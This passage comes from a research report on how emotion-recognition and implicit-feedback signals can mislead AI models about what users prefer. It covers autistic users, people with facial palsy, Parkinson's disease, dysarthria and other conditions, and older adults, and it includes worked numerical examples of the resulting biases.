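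This matters for assistants because most reactions to a reply are probably mild. If the software misses an autistic user's small signs of pleasure, the assistant needs more data to learn what that user likes. In a hypothetical example, two users each like 80% of short replies and 50% of long ones. The software detects 60% of the first user's pleased reactions and 30% of the second's, with no false positives. The assistant would need to send about 40 replies of each length to the first user, and about 100 of each to the second, to have a 95% chance of working out which length that user prefers. An assistant that treats "neutral" as "didn't like it" would do worse, because it would conclude that the second user dislikes most replies.

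The software may have overestimated positive emotion in non-autistic participants as well as underestimating it in autistic participants. Some of the mild memories were sad or angry, and people often smile a little while telling a sad story.

Foster and colleagues also showed silent clips to 379 non-autistic observers, who named each emotion and rated its intensity. The observers recognized happiness better in the non-autistic participants, but sadness and anger better in the autistic ones. They also rated the autistic participants' sadness and anger as more intense. Half of the observers knew who was autistic, but this made little difference.

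So autistic faces aren't simply harder to read. An assistant with the observers' strengths and weaknesses would notice an autistic user's annoyance but miss much of their satisfaction, much as listeners in Zhang and Pell's study missed mild happiness in a foreign language. Developers also can't assume that software will make the same mistakes as people, because the observers saw more intensity in autistic faces while the software saw more neutrality.

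### Which movements differ

For the motion-capture study *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) asked 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults to pose anger, happiness and sadness, both silently and while saying a set sentence. A phone with a depth camera tracked their faces. The researchers transferred the movements to a single computer-generated face, so that differences in face shape wouldn't affect the comparison, and measured the strength of 44 movements. The table shows how many of these movements differed between the groups.

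| Emotion | Silent pose, at its peak | While speaking, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Happiness | 20 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Sadness | 1 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Expressions of happiness differed most. In the silent poses, the autistic participants smiled less broadly, raised their cheeks and narrowed their eyes less, and their lips were more closed or rounded. While they spoke, their smiles were about as strong on average as the other participants', but their eyes and brows still moved less. This suggests that a camera might misjudge an autistic user more when they read silently than when they talk to a voice assistant. Software that relies on wrinkles around the eyes to identify a real smile could misjudge them in both cases.

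When expressing anger, the autistic participants lowered their brows less and used their mouths more. A system that relies on a furrowed brow to identify complaints would therefore miss some of theirs. This finding is hard to reconcile with Foster and colleagues' study, in which observers recognized anger better in autistic people than in non-autistic people. One likely reason for the difference is that people make different faces when they pose an emotion than when they relive one.

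Keating and colleagues cite a study by Faso and others in which autistic adults' happy expressions were harder to recognize when posed, but not when researchers evoked the feeling. Foster and colleagues did find a difference with relived happiness. An assistant would mostly see spontaneous reactions, so the 20 differences in the table may overstate the differences it would encounter.

### Alexithymia

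Some of the apparent effects of autism may come from *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is much more common among autistic people, though many non-autistic people have it too. Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, cite research suggesting that about half of autistic people have it severely.

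In the motion-capture study, participants with more alexithymia made angry and happy faces that resembled each other. While speaking, they smiled more when posing anger and turned their mouths down more when posing happiness. Autism didn't predict this overlap once the researchers took alexithymia into account. If a developer corrected for overlapping expressions only in autistic users, the correction would apply to many people who don't need it and leave out others who do.

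Expressions are a weak signal when they look similar across different emotions, and a smile that accompanies anger can lead an assistant to infer the opposite of what the person feels. Letting users explain their expressions may not help much, because someone who has trouble identifying a feeling may also have trouble explaining the expression that goes with it. They can still choose the better of two replies without naming an emotion.

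A less expressive face doesn't imply muddled feelings. In *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026) showed 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults pairs of emotional pictures and asked which picture made them feel angrier, happier or sadder. Someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C, so the researchers could measure how consistent the choices were. After they accounted for alexithymia, the groups were about equally consistent and distinguished equally well between their own emotions. Rutgers' *Getting Autism Right* describes a study in which many autistic adults described their feelings vividly, for example by comparing giddiness to bees. If autistic people's preferences are equally consistent, which nobody has shown, an assistant could learn them by asking.

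Another possibility is that the body reacts while the face stays still. Nuske and colleagues (2024) designed a study around this hypothesis, comparing bodily arousal with visible expressions in 41 autistic and 39 non-autistic children. The adults' reports of their feelings in Foster and colleagues' study are consistent with it. A wristband measuring arousal would not be enough to replace the camera, because arousal alone doesn't distinguish delight from irritation.

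### Misunderstanding in both directions

For decades, researchers mostly asked whether autistic people could recognize other people's emotions. Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, argued that non-autistic people also have trouble understanding autistic people. His *double empathy* account holds that people with very different experiences of the world struggle to understand each other, so misunderstandings between the two groups do not stem from autistic people alone.

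Milton based the idea on his own experience, other people's accounts and a small amount of interview data, but other researchers have since tested it. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people passed information along a chain, as in a game of telephone. Less information was lost when the chain was all autistic or all non-autistic than when it was mixed.

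In their own experiment, 81 people from the general population watched videos of people talking about events in their lives and continuously rated how strongly the speaker felt. The researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own. For happy stories, the average correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic speakers and 0.78 with autistic ones, and for sad stories it was 0.91 and 0.86. There was no significant difference for anger or fear. But the videos featured only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so the gap could come from those four individuals. The sadness result is also in the opposite direction to Foster and colleagues' finding, although following the strength of an emotion is a different task from naming it.

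If autistic people share a way of expressing emotion, developers could train an assistant on recordings of autistic people, labeled by autistic annotators, and expect it to work for most autistic users. If each person has their own way, that training would help much less.

Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic raters to identify posed emotions in photographs of autistic and non-autistic people. Choosing among six emotions, the raters recognized 51% of the autistic expressions and 54% of the non-autistic ones. The gap was widest for ordinary posed happiness, where non-autistic raters recognized 67% of the autistic expressions and 88% of the non-autistic ones, although the study was too small to establish that happiness differed from the other emotions. Autistic raters were no better than non-autistic raters at recognizing autistic expressions. The few autistic participants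 who saw photographs of themselves recognized more of those expressions (63%) than of other autistic people's (50%). These results suggest that the expressions made sense to the people who made them but didn't follow a shared pattern. Keating and colleagues' motion-capture recordings are consistent with this, since the autistic participants' expressions varied more from person to person.

*Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, a preprint, tested whether people empathize better with members of their own group. In its supplementary results, raters were not significantly better at judging specific emotions in members of their own group (p = 0.56). This weakens the case for a single "autistic" emotion model, but it doesn't refute Milton, whose account covers conversation and mutual understanding as well as naming emotions.

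### Why one correction would fail

Some autistic people react more visibly than average, so the simplest fix for muted expressions, amplifying every autistic user's reactions, would exaggerate theirs. In *Identifying and Describing Subtypes of Spontaneous Empathic Facial Expression Production*, Quinde Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues used automated face coding to compare 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults as they looked at emotional images. The autistic adults showed stronger spontaneous expressions in response to negative images, but not to positive ones.

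An experiment by Sheppard and colleagues also suggests that weak expressions are not the main problem. Observers watched silent videos of people reacting to a joke, a story, compliments or being kept waiting, and guessed which of these had caused each reaction. They guessed less accurately when the person was autistic. According to *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, a separate group of observers rated the intensity of the same reactions and generally found the autistic people no less expressive.

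Suppose a typical user's reactions score 0.4 for a good reply and −0.4 for a bad one, and a developer doubles the scores of three autistic users, Dana, Theo and Priya.

| User | Good reply | Bad reply | Good reply, doubled | Bad reply, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Theo | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Priya | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Doubling the score corrects for Dana's muted expressions. But Theo already reacted strongly to bad replies, and one of his reactions now outweighs those of three typical users. Priya rounds her lips when she is pleased, which the software mistakes for mild displeasure, and doubling the score makes that mistake bigger. Costa, Steffgen and Samson (2017), in *Expressive Incoherence and Alexithymia in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, mention that autistic children's expressions sometimes don't match the situation, which could produce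 errors like Priya's. But Quinde Zlibut and colleagues found no evidence that such mismatches were more common among the autistic adults they studied.

A developer would also have to know which users are autistic. Many people have no diagnosis or wouldn't want to give it to a software company, and guessing from the face works badly. Rasool and Washington (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, tried to distinguish 50 videos of autistic people from 50 of non-autistic people. Given one video from each group, their model would correctly pick out the autistic person's about 54% of the time using only automatically extracted features, and 76% of the time after human annotators replaced features from frames where the software had low confidence or produced no result. At the strictest setting, annotators replaced features from 597 of 1,000 frames.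 Even if the guessing worked, it would be hard to justify an assistant that tried to diagnose its users to interpret their smiles.

Learning each person's reactions is more promising and doesn't require a diagnosis. An assistant would still need explicit feedback to interpret Priya correctly, and separate scales for positive and negative reactions to interpret Theo correctly. As Rudovic's therapy study showed, the people for whom the general model is least accurate may also benefit least from this approach.

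### Voice, eye contact and timing

Autistic speakers often use pitch, loudness and pace differently from other people, according to *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues*. An assistant may mistake a usually flat voice for constant boredom, or a usually loud or varied one for constant excitement. The acoustic differences are documented, but their effect on an assistant's idea of what someone likes is an inference. Tools such as Hume AI's predict how human listeners would judge a recording, so they would reproduce any misunderstanding by those listeners.

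A cheerful voice assistant might also count an unreturned smile as coldness, and so could misread autistic users. In *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults*, autistic adults could hear a smile in a voice, but their own facial muscles didn't mirror it. *The Interplay between Emotion and Cognition in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, likewise reports that autistic people tend to copy others' expressions less and direct fewer expressions at other people. Nobody seems to have tested whether assistants make this mistake.

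Many autistic people find eye contact unpleasant. This shouldn't matter much when they read text, but it could matter with an animated character such as Nuance Labs' Emma, since the company treats gaze as a turn-taking signal. A user who looks away to listen might seem to have lost interest or finished speaking. That would be another shifted baseline, again inferred rather than tested.

Pauses can also be misread. Jertberg, Begeer and colleagues (2025), in *Intact but protracted facial and prosodic emotion recognition among autistic adults*, found that autistic adults recognized emotions in faces and voices accurately but took longer. If an assistant's tone carries part of the meaning, some users may need an extra moment before they answer, and a system tuned to typical pauses could mistake that moment for hesitation or interrupt them.

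Sensations make every kind of nonverbal cue harder to interpret. Zolyomi and Snyder (2021), in *Social-Emotional-Sensory Design Map for Affective Computing Informed by Neurodivergent Experiences*, interviewed 18 autistic young adults and found that their emotions were closely tied to what they were sensing and whom they were with. One participant, called Sarah, described taking in an intense world that she couldn't block out. If she looks tense while reading a good answer, the cause might be a humming light rather than the answer.

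Autistic people seem less likely to be misread from their words than from nonverbal cues. In a 2017 study by Sasson and colleagues, non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic people than of others when they watched short videos, but not when they read transcripts of what was said. The study measured first impressions rather than preferences, but the result is a reason to give a typed "yes, that's what I needed" more weight than the facial expression that came with it.

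### ADHD and dyslexia

ADHD can make it hard to keep attention on one thing, so a reader may look away from a reply they find useful. They may also become absorbed in something that has little to do with what they asked. Gaze would then still partly reflect preference, but it would be a weak signal because it would vary for many other reasons. Someone who moves around a lot may also leave the webcam's view, which interrupts the signal. A personal baseline could help, although attention may differ between a morning on medication and an evening after it has worn off.

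These are inferences from how ADHD affects attention. Chang and colleagues excluded workers who looked at the replies too little. If people with ADHD were more likely to be excluded, developers can learn little about them from the accuracy of the remaining data.

Dyslexia makes reading slower and more effortful, so it raises the baseline for reading time, and by more for longer texts. Suppose Marcus, who is dyslexic, reads 120 words a minute and a typical user reads 240. If both read to the end, Marcus takes 15 seconds longer on a 60-word reply and 60 seconds longer on a 240-word reply.

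| Reader | Short reply | Long reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 15 seconds | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Marcus | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 90 seconds |

If the system treats extra seconds as evidence of liking, it will infer that Marcus prefers long replies twice as strongly as the typical user does, even though both only read what was on the screen. He may well prefer short replies, because long ones take him more effort. Comparing his time per word with his own average would remove this error, but not the one Aiko faced with harder replies.

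Marcus might also have software read replies aloud. He could then be looking anywhere, and the text might not scroll. A system that recorded the reply as unread would infer that he disliked it, even though it had no evidence either way. As with ADHD, no published test seems to show how often any of this happens with an assistant.

### Microsoft's Expressiveness Mirror

*Lessons Learned in Designing AI for Autistic Adults* (Begel, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Expressiveness Mirror, a tool built by Microsoft researchers that showed autistic people how software interpreted their faces during a video call. The tool displayed emojis for six emotions next to the user's own picture, along with a bar that grew as the face became more expressive. The researchers had too little data from autistic people to train the software, so they used data that presumably came from non-autistic faces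 and raters. They presented the output as a guide to how a non-autistic person might interpret the user's face.

Five autistic adults reacted enthusiastically to recorded conversations between non-autistic actors, with emotion labels that a designer had chosen by hand. One said, "1000% I want this." But when the team later tested working software on autistic users' own faces, the reactions in the first seven sessions were so negative that the researchers cancelled the second week of the study.

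Participants found the software inaccurate and distracting. One complained that the happy emoji lit up all the time, and another saw it show happiness and sadness at once. Most were comfortable interpreting basic emotions themselves and wanted help with stress, anxiety, confusion or sarcasm instead. An assistant would also learn more about a reply from several of these, especially confusion, than from a happy or sad face.

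The bar came closest to pressuring people to perform. One participant saw that her conversation partner's bar was much longer than hers and wondered, "am I supposed to be more expressive?" The autistic participants did tend to have shorter bars than the person they were talking to. Her remark was only one from a small study, and the other complaints were mostly about accuracy and usefulness. Still, the researchers had hoped that users would respond to the display by adjusting their faces or explaining their feelings, and either response requires the autistic person to do the work.

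In *I Have to Actively Think About Making Facial Expressions (An Autistic Perspective)*, Heidel (2020) writes that making expressions takes active concentration and can be exhausting. Katirai warns that workers may make that effort for software at work. If autistic users did the same for an assistant, the assistant would record their smiles as approval.

Users of the Mirror also tended to misunderstand what it measured, thinking it showed their true emotions. When its emojis didn't match what they thought they felt, some blamed the software and others doubted their understanding of their own feelings. They could at least see the emojis and object to them, which is harder with an assistant that adapts without showing what it has inferred.

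## Disabilities and illnesses that change the face, voice, gaze or movement

An autistic user's smile may look unusual, but the muscles that form it usually work normally. Damage to a nerve, a muscle, an eye or part of the brain can hide a reaction or make it look like a different one. In most of these conditions, the person's preferences are as clear as anyone else's. Researchers have tested software mainly on faces, much less on voices, and hardly at all on the gaze or mouse movements of disabled people reading an assistant's replies.

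### Facial palsy

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, usually on one side. About 20–30% of patients never fully recover, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*. *Bilateral muscle activation in postparalytic facial synkinesis* describes how their nerves may regrow towards the wrong muscles, so that an eye closes whenever they speak or eat.

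A mouth that droops at rest shifts the baseline against which an assistant judges expressions. A one-sided smile is at best a weak signal of pleasure, and if the software mistakes it for a sneer, it will infer displeasure instead. Misdirected nerves that narrow the eyes could also produce false evidence of pleasure, because narrowed eyes are supposed to distinguish a real smile from a polite one.

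*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Dusseldorp, Guarin and colleagues, 2019) used emotion-detection software to score deliberate smiles. The smiles of 10 people without facial palsy scored 100% for joy and zero for negative emotion. In 30 patients with facial palsy, the median scores were 15% for joy and 60% for negative emotion before surgery to restore the smile, and 84% and zero afterward. Patients whom laypeople rated as more disfigured also tended to score higher for negative emotion, so the software partly reproduced the way strangers see these faces.

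The size of the gap depends on the software and the patients. ENTtoday describes a study of 68 patients with facial palsy whose surgeons removed a muscle that pulls down the corner of the mouth. Software scored their smiles at 40% happiness before the operation and 51% afterwards. In earlier studies, people without palsy scored about 68%.

Training on the faces of patients with facial palsy can make emotion recognition much more accurate for them. For *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, Xu and colleagues collected pictures of 45 patients showing six emotions. Training on palsy data raised accuracy from 24%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing, to 67%. Accuracy was still lower for severe paralysis (62%) than for mild (72%).

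An assistant could also learn what one patient's smile looks like, but treatment may then change it. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) tested 11 patients before and three weeks after botulinum toxin injections, which relax overactive muscles. The patients' faces moved more symmetrically and they reported better social well-being, but the software's scores for happiness and six other emotions did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the software adds up muscle movements, which the injections had reduced.

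Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, usually paralyses both sides of the face. A smile detector has almost nothing to measure, so an AI assistant can infer almost nothing about the person's preferences from their facial expressions.

### Why trackers lose some faces

Before scoring an expression, many programs locate landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. If a program misplaces these landmarks, its expression score will probably be wrong too.

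*Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues, 2019) compared a popular tracker's facial landmarks with those three clinicians had marked by hand. The average error was 7.1% of the distance between the eyes for healthy people and 8.6% for patients. If the eyes are 6 cm apart, those errors are roughly 4 mm and 5 mm. The difference is small, but a faint smile may move the mouth by only a few millimetres, and some of the most obvious errors were around the lips.

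Retraining the tracker on 1,440 photographs of patients reduced its error on patients' faces to 6.0%, with no loss of accuracy on healthy faces. The original training set had about eight times as many photographs, all of healthy people. The test included only 10 patients and 10 healthy people. The same clinic took all the patients' photographs in good, consistent lighting, which probably helped, and tracking faces through a webcam in a dim kitchen would be harder.

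Bandini, Rezaei and colleagues (2021), in *A New Dataset for Facial Motion Analysis in Individuals with Neurological Disorders*, found that ready-made face trackers also made larger errors on people with stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyses muscles, than on healthy people of similar age. Their dataset covers only 36 people.

Dementia is a harder case because retraining did not remove the gap. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven trackers on 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 with dementia. They counted a fit as successful if its error was below 5% of the face's diagonal. The trackers' average success rate was 80% for the healthy group and 64% for the group with dementia. The tracker that did best on healthy faces also had the largest gap, at 92% against 70%, so a developer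 who chose it for its overall accuracy would have chosen the most unequal option.

Retraining several of the trackers on various combinations of datasets, including faces from the same two groups, improved results for both groups but left a large difference between them. All the participants were older adults, so age alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease damages brain circuits that depend on dopamine, making movements slower and smaller. In the face, this causes *hypomimia*, or facial masking. People blink and smile less, and their faces may look fixed or stern. *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease* reports that human raters found masking in 45% of newly diagnosed, untreated patients, and software found it in 57%.

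People with Parkinson's disease usually still feel emotions, even when their faces show less. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment by Simons and colleagues in which patients watching funny videos showed less on their faces than healthy people but reported similar amusement. In another experiment, Simons's group surprised participants with a gift. According to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, 73% of the patients smiled, compared with 84% of healthy people, but only 36% of the patients gave a smile that wrinkled the corners of the eyes. Camera software would therefore still detect many patients' smiles, but it would miss more of them if it counted only smiles that wrinkle the corners of the eyes.

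Simons and colleagues also asked participants to pose expressions that didn't match a smell, such as smiling at a foul odour. The patients were less able to hide their disgust. If this extends to everyday politeness, their smiles may be rarer but more reliable than other people's, and an assistant that discounts smiles as politeness would be wrong to discount theirs.

Masking doesn't always produce a still face. *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients* reports that one patient's face moved strongly even in the neutral state, because he could not relax the muscles well. Software could mistake that tension for a constant reaction if it had no recording of his neutral face for comparison.

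People also misread the faces of patients with Parkinson's disease. WYSO's *doctors may misread expressions when seeing a parkinsons patient* (2011) describes a study in which Linda Tickle-Degnen of Tufts University and her colleagues showed 284 American and Taiwanese health practitioners videotaped interviews with 24 patients from the same two countries. In *Facial Masking*, a page from the American Parkinson Disease Association, Tickle-Degnen says that masking consistently leads practitioners, even experts, to perceive depression, deception, hostility and apathy. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* adds that the more severe the masking, the more observers see boredom and depression, whatever the person's actual state. Software trained on such observers' labels would have the same bias.

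Some flat expressions in Parkinson's disease do reflect how the patient feels. *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some studies have found more apathy among patients with masking, while others have found no link between masking and depression. But an assistant can't tell from a patient's face whether the cause is apathy or stiff muscles.

Asking users to declare the condition would miss those who don't know they have it. In people with a sleep disorder that often leads to Parkinson's disease, facial masking (reduced facial expression) can appear up to ten years before diagnosis, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*.

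### Baselines that move with medication

The usual treatment for Parkinson's disease, levodopa, raises dopamine in the brain. Patients call the hours when the drug is working "on" and the hours when it isn't "off". In a study of 89 patients that Bianchini and colleagues describe, clinicians rated facial masking as significantly milder in the on state. Most of the research on this effect uses small groups, and the raters often knew whether patients had taken the drug.

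Abrami, Gunzler and colleagues (2021) tried to detect the change automatically in *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*. Their software gave a higher masking score in the off state than in the on state for 22 of 35 patients, while a neurologist did for 16. The neurologist's five-point scale was too coarse to register small changes, so many scores were probably tied. When the software used only the short interviews, it was right for 18 of 33 patients, which is close to chance. The drug's effect on the face therefore seems real on average but varies from person to person.

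One personal average is not enough for someone whose facial expressiveness changes. Suppose that Walter's smile scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 when his medication is working ("on"), and 0.10 and 0.04 when it has worn off ("off"). The assistant calibrates itself in the morning, shortly after his first dose. That afternoon, when he is off, he likes a reply and scores 0.14. His z-score is (0.14 − 0.30)/0.10 = −1.6 against the morning baseline, which looks like clear displeasure, but (0.14 − 0.10)/0.04 = +1.0 against his off baseline.

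More data will not fix this if the assistant pools all his scores. If Walter reads recipes while his medication is working and does his paperwork when it isn't, the assistant will conclude that he likes its recipes and dislikes its help with forms. A baseline that uses only the last half hour would follow the medication better, but it would also treat half an hour of bad replies as normal. Walter could tell the assistant when he takes his pills, but that would give a software company his medication schedule.

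The way a system collects its baseline can also lead to misreadings. Bianchini and colleagues write that after damage to the brain's motor areas, as in some strokes, people often can't smile on command but still smile spontaneously. In Parkinson's disease, spontaneous expressions tend to suffer more than posed ones, although the studies disagree about how well patients can pose. A calibration routine that asks for a smile could therefore underestimate a stroke survivor's spontaneous expressions and overestimate Walter's.

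### Getting the words right and the tone wrong

When someone has an unusual voice, a speech system can get the words wrong, misread the tone, or both. *Dysarthria*, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system, can affect breathing, voice, articulation and *prosody*, the rhythm and melody of speech. *Facial muscle movements in patients with Parkinson's disease undergoing phonation tests* reports that patients' voices mainly become quieter, less clear, shaky and hoarse. An assistant could infer boredom from such a voice even if it transcribes every word correctly, as it could with autistic speakers whose voices are usually flat.

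Speech recognition errors can also annoy users, and the system can then attribute that annoyance to the wrong cause. Suppose Leila, who has dysarthria, asks for a bus time and the assistant tells her about bath time for toddlers. She repeats the question slowly and loudly. The software correctly detects irritation, but the system records that she dislikes short, cheerful answers, when she was actually annoyed at being misheard.

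Most of the evidence is about how well systems recognize words. *CO-VADA* (2025), a paper on making speech-emotion models fairer, cites earlier findings that speech systems perform significantly worse for people with disorders such as dysarthria. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests commercial products at different levels of severity, but it measures transcription, so it can't show whether a system mistakes a contented voice for a bored one. Researchers have tried to recognize emotion in dysarthric speech with models trained on typical speech. But nobody seems to have published a test of current emotion models on dysarthric, stuttered or deaf speech in 2025 or 2026.

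*CO-VADA*'s remedy illustrates why such a test is necessary. It gives recordings another speaker's voice while keeping their emotional content, which discourages a model from associating particular voices with particular emotions. This might help a speaker who is only hoarse, but dysarthria can alter the pitch and rhythm that carry the emotion, so changing the voice leaves much of the problem in place.

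Stuttering mainly affects timing. Systems that detect when someone is speaking can mistake a stuttered pause for silence, and language models trained on fluent speech may "correct" repeated sounds into words the speaker didn't say, according to *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*. The survey also describes systems that cut off people with dementia, who need to pause mid-sentence to plan what to say next. OpenAI warns that long pauses may trigger a reply. This is a minor inconvenience for most users, but people who stutter or have dementia could face it in nearly every conversation.

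A system that interprets hesitation as doubt would infer that a person who stutters is unsure about its replies. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on stuttered speech and surveyed 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech therapists. The review and survey showed that researchers' priorities differ from what these groups say they need, even for the more basic task of recognizing words.

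People who have been deaf since early childhood learn to speak while hearing little or nothing of their own voice, so their pitch and loudness may differ from a hearing speaker's for reasons unrelated to mood. In American Sign Language, lowered brows mark questions such as "who" and "where", so software that treats a furrowed brow as a complaint would misread a signer's ordinary questions.

### Eyes that a webcam cannot follow

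Software that estimates gaze from a webcam typically shows the user several dots to look at and learns how their eyes appear when they look at each one. This assumes that the user can see the dots, hold their eyes on them and keep their head fairly still.

Blind users can't complete the procedure, so the software has no gaze data for them. Someone with low vision may read with their face a few centimetres from the screen, where the camera can't see their eyes. Or they may enlarge the text until one sentence fills the window, which gives the software a very different reading pattern to interpret.

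In *strabismus*, the two eyes point in different directions. If the person always looks with the same eye, the difference is constant and calibration may correct for it. But some people switch between eyes. If the eyes point 10 degrees apart and the screen is 60 cm away, a switch turns both eyes enough to move the estimated gaze point about 10 cm, even though the person is still reading the same word.

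*Nystagmus* makes the eyes move back and forth involuntarily. A swing of 3 degrees covers about 3 cm of the same screen, or a few words. The system could still identify which paragraph someone is reading but not which phrase made them stop, and it might misclassify the movement as restless skimming.

Facial palsy can also affect cues from the eyes, because an eyelid may droop or fail to close. In *Using Eye Aspect Ratio to Enhance Fast and Objective Assessment*, even a model trained on patients with facial paralysis mislocated the eye region 17.1% of the time.

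Requirements like the accuracy check in IFLLM probably screen out many people with these conditions before a study begins.

### Tremor, switches and screen readers

A tremor adds pointer movement unrelated to attention. Averaging the pointer's position over a second or so removes much of it. Total distance travelled and the number of changes in direction are less reliable, because a tremor inflates both, which can look like agitation.

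Some people with severe motor impairments use *switch access*, in which a highlight moves through the options on the screen and the user presses a single button when it reaches the right one. There may be no pointer. The time before each press depends largely on how fast the highlight is set to move, so a model trained on mouse users would mistake the effect of that setting for a sign of the user's interest.

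People with advanced ALS often control a computer with their eyes. Looking at a key for a moment types it, and looking at "scroll down" scrolls the page. A long look may therefore be a command instead of a sign of interest.

Screen readers, which read text aloud or send it to a braille display, also change the reading times and navigation patterns that a system records. Experienced users often set the speech much faster than ordinary talking. At 480 words a minute, a 240-word reply takes 30 seconds, half the time a typical sighted reader needs, so a system that equates time with liking would rate the listener as half as interested. A system could also mistake using keyboard commands to jump between headings for giving up, even when the listener has found what they wanted.

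One illness can distort several nonverbal cues at once, so ignoring one unreliable cue and relying on the others may not prevent misreading. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, soften the voice and slow hand movements. A system that assumes the errors are independent will treat these three apparent signs of boredom as strong evidence that the person is bored, although the disease causes all three.

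### Blanks stored as neutral

Storing a missing reaction as zero, or "neutral", can do worse than make a user look lukewarm, because reactions are missing more often for some replies than for others. Suppose Rosa, who has low vision, leans out of the camera's view to read long replies. On a scale from −1 to 1, her reactions average 0.3 for short replies and 0.6 for long ones.

| | Short replies | Long replies |
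|---|---|---|
| Replies shown | 10 | 10 |
| Reactions the camera caught | 10 | 3 |
| Average of caught reactions | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average with blanks stored as 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

If the blanks are stored as zeros, the system infers that Rosa prefers short replies, and more data will only make it more certain. Leaving the blanks out correctly ranks long replies above short ones, but with reactions to only three long replies, the system should remain unsure and perhaps ask her. Leaving them out can still mislead the system. If she leans in only when a reply interests her, the three reactions the camera caught come from her least favourite long replies.

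Recording blanks as zeros does more damage when a developer pools data across users. If most users average 0.4, a user whose channel is always blank appears less satisfied than nearly everyone else. A reward model trained on those records could score answers about screen-reader settings or wheelchair repairs poorly, because the channel is often blank for the people who ask for them.

Software can't always detect that a signal is missing. A camera can clearly capture the face of someone with Moebius syndrome, which weakens or paralyzes the facial muscles, and the software may report "neutral" with high confidence. A face tracker can also return a full set of landmarks when it has failed to fit them to the face. Developers therefore need to record whether a channel, such as facial expression, can carry information from this person, separately from whether the camera found a face.

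### People who cannot give ratings

Removing nonverbal sensing altogether would disadvantage people who can't press a rating button or say what they want, but many of them can still give explicit feedback in other ways. Someone with ALS who can't speak or move their hands may be able to choose "yes" or "no" with their eyes, and that deliberate answer is better evidence than anything software could infer from their face.

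Others can't, including some people with severe dementia or with profound intellectual and physical disabilities. Families and carers already interpret their sounds, movements and expressions, often learning over years whether a particular person's hum means contentment or pain. A device that recognized such signals could help a new carer who hasn't had time to learn them.

The measured evidence is strongest for pain. Asgarian and colleagues used recordings of older adults lying still and then moving with a physiotherapist's help to identify painful areas. Trained coders scored the pain with two methods validated for people with severe dementia. This works partly because the coders look for specific movements and the likely cause is known. Pain is also a much narrower target than a preference for one reply over another. Developers are now trying to supply more training data, including the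 computer-generated faces in *SynPAIN* (2025).

The people who might benefit most are also among those whose faces the trackers lose most often. A monitor that relied on the face could also miss pain in patients with Parkinson's disease when a dose of medication had worn off. Bianchini and colleagues cite research that found these patients show less pain on their faces in this "off" state.

Preferences are harder to check because nobody can ask the person whether the device was right. A carer's judgement can serve as the label, but Tickle-Degnen's work suggests that even experts may misinterpret a face. Behaviour is a better test. Specialists in profound disability have long used a method in which they repeatedly present objects or activities, record which ones a person approaches, and then check whether the person will do something to get them, such as press a large switch. A music player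 could use the same method by offering two songs in varying order over several weeks and giving switch presses more weight than smiles.

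## Older adults and children

Faces, voices and reading speeds also change in healthy people, slowly over adult life and quickly in childhood. Researchers have measured how well software recognizes the expressions of older adults and children, but nobody seems to have tested how well it infers which replies these groups prefer.

### Lower accuracy on older faces

Early tests could easily miss age bias. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a report on an expression-recognition competition, found no major age bias, but it put everyone aged 40 or over in one group, and most of its web pictures showed young people. In *Female, white, 27?* (2022), Pahl, Rieger and colleagues found that age was the strongest bias in two recognition algorithms. Both did best on people under 34 and much worse on older people.

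Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Sighthound. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults, and none averaged more than 68% on the older group.

Explaining the gap took longer, partly because few researchers were studying it. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) cites a systematic review that found only 31 deep-learning studies of older people's expressions from 2015 to September 2024, and only six of those examined whether age affected accuracy. Many researchers couldn't have checked, because their data doesn't record age. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) reports that only 26% of 92 face-image datasets include any information about age.

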